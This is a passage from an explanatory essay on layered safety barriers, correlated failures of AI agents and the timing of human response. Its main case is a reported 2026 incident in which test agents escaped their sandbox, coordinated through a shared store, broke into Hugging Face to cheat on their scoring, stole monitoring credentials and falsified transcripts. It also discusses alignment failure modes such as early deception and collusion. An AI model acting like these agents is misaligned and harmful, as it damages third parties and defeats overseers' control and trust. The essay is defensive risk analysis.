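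3θ² − 2θ³

When θ is 0.5, this also comes to 0.5, so voting achieves nothing in the example above. Voting helps if θ is smaller. If each version had a 10 per cent chance of failing on a tenth of the inputs, a typical version would again fail on 1 per cent of all inputs, but the vote would fail on only 0.28 per cent. Voting therefore corrects mistakes that a minority of developers would make, but it makes the result worse on inputs that most of them would get wrong.

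### Deliberate diversity

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so each method has its own function, θ_A or θ_B, and its own average, p_A or p_B. The chance that both versions fail is then:

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This result is more encouraging than Eckhardt and Lee's, in which the extra term cannot be negative.

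Achieving this takes very different methods. Suppose again that each method has a 50 per cent chance of failing on its own hardest 2 per cent of inputs. If those inputs don't overlap at all, the two versions never fail together. If a tenth of each method's hard inputs are also hard for the other, the versions fail together five times as often as independent versions would. They fail together less often than independent versions would only if the overlap is below 2 per cent of each method's hard inputs.

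The company has some reason to expect its permission check and its monitor to have few failures in common, provided the two don't share code or data. The permission check, a short program that compares names with a list, may fail on a new database that nobody has added to the list. The monitor, a language model that reads the agent's actions, may handle the new database but miss a gradual change. Ghanem argues that conventional analysis tools and mathematical proofs can restore independence for the kinds of fault they cover. A human reviewer can help too, but one who reads the AI's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer independent of it.

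Ghanem also proposes a way to measure the overlap between a model that writes code and a checker that looks for flaws in it. Testers divide the checker's miss rate on the model's own flaws by its miss rate on independently inserted flaws. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a ratio below 1 means the two do better than they would if independent. The company could calculate a similar ratio for its monitor. If the monitor missed 10 per cent of all staged actions but 40 per cent of those that got past the permission check, the ratio would be 4.

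### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program, and a vote among the results determines the output. Its supporters expected it to make software much more reliable, provided the versions failed independently. Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, and John Knight tested this assumption in 1986.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program in Pascal from the same specification. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the main trial of a million random inputs. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometric calculations.

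Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Twelve combinations failed to deliver the required program, five programs crashed and four gave a wrong answer in the first 200 tests. The other 48 programs went on to the million random tests.

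On 429 of the tests, at least two programs failed. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such tests would be expected. Many pairs of programs failed on exactly the same tests even though they were written in different programming languages.

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake. Two conditions in the specification depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is enormous even though a small one would contain them. The specification itself caused another shared failure because it did not define how to measure an angle, and two correct methods gave different answers after rounding.

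Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and counted how often each group's majority vote failed.

| | Single programs | Voting groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 48 | 17,296 |
| Average failures in a million tests | 387 | 131 |
| Median failures | 0 | 0 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| Most failures | 10,469 | 419 |

They regard this as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, the averages overstate the benefit for most programs, because the worst program accounted for more than half of all failures and the other 47 averaged about 173 each. If failures had been independent, the average group would have failed less than once in a million tests instead of 131 times.

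The published counts suggest that voting removed mistakes that few programs made, including almost all of the worst program's 10,469 failures, but hardly reduced the errors that many programs shared. The counts fit a simple pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 tests. Under that pattern, a randomly chosen program would fail any one of those tests 37.5 per cent of the time, and a randomly chosen group would fail it 31 per cent of the time.

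The experiment used one specification and one program from each combination, so the exact numbers could differ for another task. Correlated failures made the voting groups far less reliable than they would have been with independent failures, though on average the groups were still better than single programs.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 programming-contest problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They excluded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs.

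If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they should share an average of F₁F₂/T failures by chance alone. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share an average of 0.9 failures. In the study, 65.9 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance on ordinary inputs, and 71.8 per cent did so on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem allows.

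Majority voting among five programs raised the average chance of solving a problem completely from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain. Using different programming languages helped a little, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. The best pair of models reached 0.97, but the best single model reached 0.98 without voting. A developer with one very good model and several weaker ones may therefore lose reliability by using majority voting.

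Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same origin. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error, which was to account for the overall size of a grid but not for how its values were arranged. Two such programs may share few failures in one set of tests and many more in another, so a low overlap in test failures is weak evidence that two programs have different faults.

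Their formula treats every test as equally hard, so some of the measured correlation may only reflect the difficulty of particular tests. This hardly matters to someone who wants to use one program as a backup for another, because correlation of this kind causes joint failures whether or not the programs have anything else in common. It is the kind of correlation that Eckhardt and Lee's result describes.

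Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems the best case for independence because the problems are small and precisely specified. On the other hand, they left out problems that most programs solved and did not test the largest models. They found that stronger models had less in common with other models, so newer systems may produce somewhat more varied failures.

### Agents that run on the same model

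Companies often use one AI agent to continue or review another's work. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often two such agents fail on the same task. Both agents ran on Mistral Small, a mid-sized model, and carried out 6,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. Ordinary code scored each result, so no AI judge could bias the scores.

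The first agent failed on 39.4 per cent of tasks and the second on 37.2 per cent. Both failed on 36.3 per cent, compared with the 14.6 per cent expected if their failures had been independent. When at least one agent failed on a task, both did so 90 per cent of the time.

This figure may partly reflect mistakes passed between agents. The second agent received the first agent's output, so a mistake by the first could cause the second to fail even if they shared no weakness. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have separated passed-on mistakes from shared weaknesses. But they also tested agents on the same model that worked on a task without seeing each other's output. Both agents failed on 83 to 85 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed, and passed-on mistakes can't explain that overlap.

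The overlap also depends on how often the agents fail. When a much stronger model, Grok 4.5, replaced the first agent, it failed on only 1.7 per cent of tasks, and the overlap dropped to 29 per cent. The two agents still failed together far more often than independent ones would have. The second agent failed on all 33 tasks on which Grok failed, and on only 80 others out of nearly 1,900.

Bhardwaj and colleagues predicted that failures would become less correlated if the second agent ran on a different model from the same vendor, and even less correlated if the model came from another vendor. Changing the model did reduce the correlation, but also changing the vendor made no consistent difference. They tried only one alternative model of each kind in the main experiment, so this doesn't show that vendors are generally irrelevant.

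The study is a preprint, and the researchers wrote both the rules the agents had to follow and the code that scored them. This could distort the absolute failure rates. It is less likely to explain the difference between agents running on the same model and agents running on different ones, since both groups had the same rules and scoring.

Correlated failures help a company that needs both agents to succeed, because the failures are concentrated in fewer tasks. In the main experiment, both agents succeeded on about 60 per cent of tasks, compared with the 38 per cent expected if their failures were independent. Correlation becomes dangerous when a company treats one agent as a backup for the other. When the first agent failed, the second failed 92 per cent of the time, although it failed on only 37 per cent of tasks overall.

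### The component that combines the results

Voting also adds a new component, the program that counts the votes. If this voter fails with probability *v*, and the agents' majority is wrong with probability *m*, then the whole system fails with probability:

P(system fails) = v + (1 − v)m

Adding agents can reduce *m*, but the result cannot fall below *v*. Tunctürk and colleagues therefore describe the voter as a single point of failure. In fault-tree terms, it is a minimal cut set with one member.

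Three models read official web pages and listed the hazards of nine chemical substances, making ten attempts each per substance. On the seven substances with more than one hazard statement, the best model made no mistakes, the middle one failed on 7 of 69 attempts, and the weakest failed on 30 of 70. A vote among the three models corrected all but one of these failures. In that case, a server error removed one model's answer, so the other two had to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard. Testing the models separately would not have revealed this weakness in the rule for combining answers.

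Tunctürk and colleagues estimated that a voter that failed on 5 per cent of demands would largely cancel the vote's advantage over the middle model. The vote did not clearly do better than the best model, which is consistent with the results on the contest problems. The study covered only nine substances, so it is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a measurement of these models.

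The invented company does not use a vote, but it could have the same weakness. Its permission check and its monitor might both rely on one gateway program to stop the agent. If the gateway crashes and lets commands through, both barriers can detect an unauthorised action and still fail to stop it.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

AI developers also describe their methods of training safe models as layers of defence. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) asked whether these layers have the same weaknesses, or "holes" in the Swiss cheese model.

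They compared seven alignment techniques, which are ways to make a model behave as its developers intend:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system does the rating, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
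- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system would explain and predict, but would not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

For each technique, they considered seven conditions that might make it fail. Developers might find it too costly. AI might become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. A model might learn early in training to feign good behaviour. Several AI systems might collude. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in general (emergent misalignment). Judging an answer might be no easier than producing it. A model might generalise from its training in a dangerous way, for example by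 behaving well only in situations that resemble the training.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition could defeat the technique.

| Technique | Cost | Extreme or sudden capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Answers hard to judge | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
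| Weak-to-strong training | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same rating on every failure condition, and human feedback differs from them only on collusion. These three are also the cheap techniques that fit easily into current training methods, but combining them adds little variety. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Apart from cost, dangerous generalisation is the only condition that could defeat both. It could also defeat every other technique except Scientist AI, which nobody has yet shown to be competitive with ordinary models.

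Some of the answers are debatable. Dung and Mai write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, and that extreme capability is a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the table is more favourable on all three points. The cost column differs from the others because one technique can make up for another's blind spot but can't lower the other technique's cost.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it contains no probabilities. A "yes" in their table means only that failure is a real possibility. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail with different models or in different situations. The table is therefore more like a list of possible common causes of failure than an estimate of correlation. Researchers can use it to look for techniques that fail for different reasons, but not to calculate how safe a combination is.

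It also leaves out monitoring and other safeguards that act after training. The company's permission check, for instance, blocks a forbidden command whether the agent is deceptive or merely confused, as long as the agent can't obtain other credentials. A simple barrier like this may add more protection to a well-trained model than another training technique would.

### What redundancy is still worth

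Correlated failures make it wrong to multiply the barriers' failure probabilities, but redundant barriers still help. With the permission check as its only barrier, the invented company would suffer serious harm once a year. If all three barriers failed independently, adding the monitor and the employee would make this harm fifty times rarer. With the wrong labels in the inventory, adding them makes it between eight and nine times rarer, which is still a good reason to have them.

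The company can also set a safe, though not very useful, upper limit on the risk without assuming that the barriers fail independently. The three can't all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, which here is once a year.

Bhardwaj and colleagues show how to improve on such limits by measuring joint failures and calculating the worst case that fits the measurements. In one test, all four agents succeeded together on 53 per cent of tasks. The results for single agents and pairs guaranteed a success rate of at least 25 per cent, and adding the results for groups of three raised this to 41 per cent. The calculation doubles in size with each additional agent, so it suits a few barriers better than a long chain.

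They warn against filling the gap with a standard statistical model of how failures are related. In a simulation where the model was slightly wrong, a bound that should have held 95 per cent of the time held 36 per cent of the time with 250 trials. With 2,000 trials it held 1 per cent of the time, because the extra data narrowed the range around the wrong value.

The company's most useful joint measurement is how often the permission check and the monitor miss the same action. Its ordinary logs contain too few cases, so staff would have to stage actions in a test environment and record what each barrier would have done on its own. Suppose they stage 2,000 representative actions and both barriers miss the same ten. The company could then claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the two fail together on less than 1 per cent of unauthorised actions. At that rate, serious harm would happen at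 most 0.2 times a year, even if the employee never noticed anything. This is ten times the 0.02 obtained by multiplication, but the company could defend it without assuming that any of its barriers are independent.

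## Is there time to respond between stages?

In the invented company's event tree, the employee limits the damage in 80 per cent of the cases that get past the permission check and the monitor. The employee can do this only if the damage develops slowly enough for them to find it and act. If they arrive after the last backup has expired, they give no protection, even if they fully understand the problem.

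All three positions depend on how much time there is to respond. Analysts who multiply failure probabilities need to know how often each barrier acts too late. Leveson and Thomas treat even a correct command as unsafe if it comes too late. A safety case that relies on control has to show that someone can act on an alarm before the harm is done.

### How delay changes a failure probability

Suppose that after the monitor misses an unauthorised action, the damage becomes permanent after 30 minutes on average. If the chance of this happening in the next minute is always the same, the time follows an exponential distribution. The probability that a response taking t minutes comes too late is then:

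P(too late) = 1 − e^(−t/30)

Such cases reach the employee 0.1 times a year. The table assumes an employee who never makes a mistake, so all the remaining risk comes from delay.

| Response time | Too late | Serious harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 3% | 0.003 |
| 5 minutes | 15% | 0.015 |
| 15 minutes | 39% | 0.039 |
| 60 minutes | 86% | 0.086 |
| 8 hours | Almost 100% | 0.1 |

The event tree's 20 per cent therefore assumes that the employee responds within seven minutes, including the time to notice the problem, alert the right person, decide what to do and do it. Chemical engineers call the available time the process safety time, and they do not count an alarm as a barrier if the operator's whole response would take longer.

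An average response time can hide the worst cases. If the agent works around the clock but the employee is on duty only eight hours a day, a problem that starts at night usually has to wait until morning. Even if the employee responds in five minutes during the day, they would be too late in about 70 per cent of cases.

A faster agent also weakens the barrier, even if nobody changes the barrier itself. If a new model works ten times as fast and cuts the average time before damage becomes permanent from thirty minutes to three, a five-minute response is too late in 81 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent.

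The company also needs to know how much the time before damage becomes permanent varies. A five-minute response would never be late if that time were always exactly 30 minutes, but it would be late in 15 per cent of cases if the time followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 minutes.

### Failures that nobody notices

Engineers usually have far more time to repair a broken barrier than to respond to an accident, if they know the barrier is broken. In his essay for MIRI, Rogero compares a flat tyre with a flat spare. A driver notices the flat tyre at once but may not discover the flat spare until it is needed. In a refinery, a rarely used valve can be stuck open without affecting production. If a furnace then malfunctions and the stuck valve prevents staff from cutting off its fuel, an expensive shutdown becomes a deadly fire.

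The company's monitor has the same problem. It crashes once in five years, and with yearly tests it is down about one time in ten when it is needed. It would be down only about 0.05 per cent of the time if it instead sent a signal every minute, a separate program alerted staff when the signals stopped, and staff restarted the monitor within a day.

Human barriers can also weaken unnoticed. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe "practical drift", in which people gradually depart from written procedures because shortcuts save effort and nothing goes wrong. The organisation discovers the drift only when an emergency forces everyone to act together quickly. A faulty instrument can also delay the response. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which further confused the operators.

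Rogero worries that AI training could turn noticeable failures into hidden ones. Developers sometimes test a model by giving it a tempting opportunity to deceive them. Training the model to pass such tests may make it more honest, or it may make it better at recognising tests and concealing what it does, and the test results would look the same either way.

### Event trees that include time

An ordinary event tree puts the barriers in a fixed order and gives each one a single probability. To build a dynamic event tree, analysts simulate the process over time and add a branch whenever events could go more than one way, such as when an alarm may or may not sound. The state of the system at that moment determines the probabilities of the new branches. Nuclear engineers use the method for accidents in which temperature and pressure keep changing while operators respond.

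Suppose that an agent is wrongly deleting 1,000 records a minute and that the loss becomes permanent after 25 minutes. A monitor scans the log every ten minutes and has a 50 per cent chance of noticing on each scan. A dynamic event tree has three end states:

- The monitor notices after ten minutes (50 per cent), and staff have 10,000 records to restore.
- It notices after 20 minutes (25 per cent), and staff have 20,000 records to restore.
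- It misses the deletions both times (25 per cent), and the loss becomes permanent.

If the agent worked twice as fast, the loss would become permanent after 12.5 minutes. The monitor would have time for only one scan, and the chance of permanent loss would double to 50 per cent. An ordinary event tree with a fixed 25 per cent failure probability would not show this change.

The method takes a lot of work because ten successive yes-or-no events produce 1,024 paths. Analysts have to drop the least likely paths, so they face the same uncertainty as with discarded cut sets.

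### How investigators use a timeline

After an accident, investigators have only one path to study, but they may know when each step happened. They combine logs, messages and witnesses' accounts in a single timeline. For each barrier, they then try to establish when the evidence was first available, when a person or system noticed it, when someone decided what to do, and when that decision took effect. If it took effect after the next stage was complete, the barrier was too late.

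The intermediate times show whether a barrier needs better detection, because it detected the problem too late, or better rules, because it detected the problem in time but the resulting decision was wrong. An investigator using CAST would then ask why the decision seemed reasonable to the people who made it.

The records may be unreliable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They had to reconstruct some of the times, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated contained passages that OpenAI's agents had falsified. Their work did not include checking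 OpenAI's own account of the incident.

### The Uber test car: 5.6 seconds

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car from Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a video of the operator.

| Time relative to impact | Event |
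|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The car's sensors detect Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | The software repeatedly changes its classification |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software recognises an imminent collision and begins a one-second delay |
| About 1 second before | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds before | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the car begins to slow |
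| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes |

The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. If it could slow by 7 metres a second every second, it needed about 29 metres to stop, so hard braking had to begin at least 1.4 seconds before impact. That left the software about 4.2 of the 5.6 seconds to decide. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it disregarded her earlier movements when predicting her path, so it recognised the danger just after that deadline.

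Hard braking at that point could still have reduced the impact speed from 39 to below 20 miles an hour, on the same assumption. But Uber had added the delay to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. It had also programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent the collision. The designers treated braking as a barrier that either works or fails, although a slower impact might have saved a life.

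An event tree would normally put the software first and the operator second, but here both had to respond within the same few seconds. The alert that should have brought in the operator came only a fifth of a second before impact. Another barrier, the car's original emergency braking system, was missing because Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving. Volvo, the manufacturer, later simulated 20 versions of the crash, and that system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

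The operator's inattention was also a hidden failure. Uber recorded video of its operators but rarely reviewed it, so the company had little chance of noticing that they were not watching the road. That failure could have developed over weeks or months, which would have given Uber plenty of time to correct it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion: two weeks of warning, then 13 hours

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They left one another messages in an internal store of software packages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that they did this mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

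The times in the table come from OpenAI's technical report, except for those on 12 and 13 July, which come from METR.

| Date and time (UTC) | What the agents did | How the barriers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed around this time, but the behaviour continued |
| 26 to 27 June | Gained administrator access to the package store | A security alert worked, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
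| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the store until it crashed | Staff found the compromise, rebuilt the store and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | The repairs had closed only some of the routes |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from Hugging Face | Its defences failed |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Ran commands on its servers | Its defences failed again |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many stopped running | An unknown external process probably ended them |
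| 13 July | Lost access | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face |

In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to administrator-level control in several. A security team that learned of the attack the next morning would have missed most of this stage. But OpenAI had two weeks to respond between the 27 June alert and the start of this stage, and more than five days after it found the compromised store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, the barrier detected the problem in time, but people made the wrong decision.

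OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting concerning behaviour. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 19 July, this would have meant a pause by about 13:03. The agents stole internal credentials at 14:43 and took control of an underlying server at 15:59, so the pause could have prevented both.

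OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, though this is the company's own judgement in hindsight. An earlier alert would have achieved little if staff had again decided to let the test continue, so the rule that they must pause when in doubt may be the more important change.

The intrusion followed a recognisable order, from internet access to stolen credentials, then internal data, then control of servers. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. When one agent found a way forward, it told the others, so they could start from the later stage without going through the earlier ones themselves.

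Using many agents also shortens each stage. Suppose one agent would need 30 days on average to find a way past a barrier. If 700 agents searched independently and their search times were exponentially distributed, the first success would come after about an hour on average. Agents running on the same model tend to try the same things, so the real gain would be smaller, but a large group may still need only hours to get past a barrier that would delay one agent for weeks.

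Some agents skipped a stage. The original attacking agents had been locked out, but material they had produced remained. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found it and used it to regain administrator access.

It is hard to say how much Hugging Face's lockout achieved, because activity had already fallen sharply by then. METR found that the eleven most important coordinating agents had all stopped by early on 12 July. OpenAI discovered its part in the attack through an alert on 19 July about separate activity inside its own network, not by watching the attack itself. An event tree that assumed a reliable late barrier at either company, based on this incident, would overstate the protection.

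### When discovery takes months

An Australian Medicare portal was accessed in 2026, and months passed between the access, its discovery and notification. A team that responds within minutes of an alarm adds little protection if the alarm comes months late.

Suppose someone gains access to personal records and starts misusing them after 60 days on average, again with an exponential distribution. The organisation takes 90 days to discover the access and another 30 days to notify the people affected, who can then protect themselves. The warning comes too late in 86 per cent of cases. Notifying people within a day of discovery would reduce this to 78 per cent, but discovering the access after ten days would reduce it to 49 per cent, even if notification still took 30 days.

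The stages can overlap here too, since misuse may begin while the organisation is still investigating. The people affected are the last barrier, and they can't act until someone tells them. If the organisation waits for a complete investigation before notifying anyone, both it and the people affected have less time to respond.

### A late barrier that held

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a software maintainer had rejected malicious code from an AI agent. A maintainer decides which proposed changes become part of a program. The rejection came late, after the agent had written and submitted the code, but before the code could reach the program's users.

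Unlike a slow response from the Uber operator or OpenAI's on-call staff, a slow review by the maintainer would delay the work without increasing the danger, because a proposed change normally doesn't affect users until someone accepts it. The stages have to happen in order because the next one can't begin without approval. The invented company could protect its records in the same way by requiring an employee to confirm the agent's deletions before they take effect, so that a slow response would only delay the work.

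Requiring a reviewer's approval protects a system only if nothing important happens before the approval. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents proposed a change to one of the company's private programs. Nobody merged it, but an automatic process ran some of the agents' code anyway. The reviewer must also recognise dangerous code, and a single rejection does not show how often reviewers do.

Pan and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents in general. They would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restrict its authority as they would an untrusted account's and require approval checks that the agent cannot waive. They also list escalating a problem too late as a separate failure.

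### When a safety response helps the attacker

A barrier can act in time and still make the next stage easier. In *Safety Graph*, Podder, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated chemical plant based on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test case in chemical engineering. They asked whether an attacker already inside the plant's office network could cause the reactor to rupture.

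They combined a fault tree, an attack graph of the steps available to the attacker, and event trees for the plant's safety procedures. A planning program then searched for a sequence of steps from the office network to the rupture.

The program found a way to disturb the reactor's pressure using only the attack graph and the fault tree, but no way to rupture the reactor. When the researchers added the safety procedures, it found one. After a pressure sensor fails, the third of six prescribed barriers is to inspect the control software from an engineering workstation. The workstation is normally disconnected, but staff connect it to the network for this check, which lets the attacker reach it and interfere with the controls.

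In an ordinary event tree, this inspection would count as a success. It followed the required procedure in the right order, yet it gave the attacker access to a later stage. The researchers reproduced the sequence on their test system. Isolating the workstation during the inspection removed the attacker's path. In the model, skipping the inspection also removed it, but a real plant would then lose the protection the inspection provides.

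The program solved the model, which has 32 faults and about 190 barriers, in 0.8 seconds, so designers can use it to examine many procedures before an attack. But the model shows only whether a path exists, not how likely it is. It also can't show whether the attacker could reach the workstation before staff disconnect it, because its time steps put the barriers in order but don't measure minutes. The model leaves out undiscovered software flaws, though such flaws were important in the Hugging Face intrusion.

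The invented company could create a similar opening. Suppose that after every suspension, an employee uses an administrator's account for an hour to check the databases. With about 100 wrong suspensions a year, the account would be in use for 100 hours, or just over 1 per cent of the time. If other agents could use it during those hours, that percentage would understate the risk, because an attacker who can provoke a suspension could make the account available whenever it was useful. The company should therefore prevent agents from using the account, however rarely staff use it.

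### Containment or prevention

OpenAI is responding to the intrusion by strengthening containment. It wants several independent controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, so that breaking through one does not give agents access to everything else. It is also developing tools to stop whole groups of tests quickly.

Late barriers can work against agents like those of July 2026. After Hugging Face revoked their access, one agent decided to wait for service to return, and another posted on the message board that its route no longer worked. OpenAI also had days in which simply stopping the tests would probably have prevented the attack. These are good reasons to invest in containment now.

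Others doubt that it will be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the intrusion a major warning shot and thought it might be the last such warning.

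Rogero thinks people mostly could not limit the damage from a hostile superintelligence once it existed. He thinks it would be wise to restrict a new AI's contact with the world while researchers study it, but he doubts that this would reduce the risk by several orders of magnitude. He therefore wants to stop anyone from building such a system, preferably through an international agreement, until people understand how to do it safely.

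The timeline shows why later barriers could be less useful against a more capable system. Such a system may complete each stage faster and hide the first stage for longer, which would leave less time between the alarm and the harm. It may also attack the barriers. On 19 July, agents stole credentials, including some for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

It is less clear how well the agents could hide in July. OpenAI states that it observed attempts to falsify records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its monitors use. METR found successful falsification in the transcripts it examined, though only on a small scale. If future agents could also falsify the monitors' logs, a rule to pause within an hour of an alert could fail because there might be no alert.

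The agents in the intrusion left many signs, and people had time to act on them, so the case cannot settle the dispute over superintelligence. It does show that analysts should not assume a late barrier would have the same probability of failure against a faster or more secretive system. Requiring approval before each stage removes the need to respond quickly, but it still depends on a reviewer who can understand what the system proposes.

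Suppose the invented company gets a new agent that acts too fast for the employee to respond and can deceive the monitor. The risk assessment could then count on neither barrier, and serious harm would rise from once in 50 years to once a year. To return to the original rate, the permission check would have to fail on no more than one unauthorised action in 1,000, instead of one in 20. Tests could support that figure for ordinary mistakes, but not for an agent that deliberately looks for weaknesses in the check. The company would therefore have good reason not to give such an agent any access to its records.

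## Can the model be complete, and can it be checked?

An analysis with STPA revealed the repeated deletions missing from the invented company's event tree, but nobody could prove that no other dangers remained. All three positions have this problem. Analysts who estimate risk add up only the scenarios they have listed. Those who study control have to think of the situations in which a command is unsafe, and people who write a safety case have to argue that no combination of parts will cause harm.

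### How a missing scenario affects the total

When the National Academies restate Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk as a set of scenarios, they add a small letter *c* to the set. It stands for "complete", and means that the set includes at least all the important scenarios. If it doesn't, the total is missing a term:

true frequency = frequency of listed scenarios + frequency of omitted scenarios

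The last term can't be negative, so if the figures for the listed scenarios are right, their sum is a lower bound on the total. Suppose the company tolerates serious harm 0.05 times a year. If it counts only unauthorised actions, which cause serious harm 0.02 times a year, it seems to be within its limit. The repeated deletions add 0.16, bringing the total to 0.18, more than three times the limit.

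A lower bound can therefore show that a system exceeds a limit, but not that it meets one. It is more useful for comparing remedies. Halving the monitor's failure probability prevents serious harm 0.01 times a year, even if nobody has thought of the repeated deletions. But a company that had missed the deletions would believe it had halved its risk when the reduction was about 6 per cent, and it would have overlooked a much better remedy.

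Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, argue that this bias is unavoidable because analysts can't assign a probability to an undiscovered kind of failure. In their example, a wire pinched during maintenance caused an unexpected shutdown at the South Texas nuclear plant in December 1995. All 57 control rods should have dropped fully into the core, but three stopped a few inches short because irradiated fuel assemblies had become prone to buckling. Engineers had tested the rods after the last refuelling, but had timed only the free fall, and the rods stuck in the braking section below it. The event revealed two previously unknown kinds of failure but did no harm, because the designers had allowed a margin for rods that didn't drop all the way.

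Wortman and Kee go too far in concluding that quantitative risk analysis always gives optimistic results. Analysts may omit some risks but exaggerate the ones they list, and these errors may cancel out. The harder problem is that nobody may be able to tell which error is larger.

### The Lewis review

Reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study faced this difficulty. Before the study began, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, an official involved had wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" In 1977, after criticism from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study.

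Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found that Rasmussen's team had not allowed for operators who improvise during an accident, as they did during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. This omission raised the team's risk estimates, while its inadequate treatment of common-cause failures lowered them. The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low overall, but they were certain that the team's margin of error, a factor of five, was too small.

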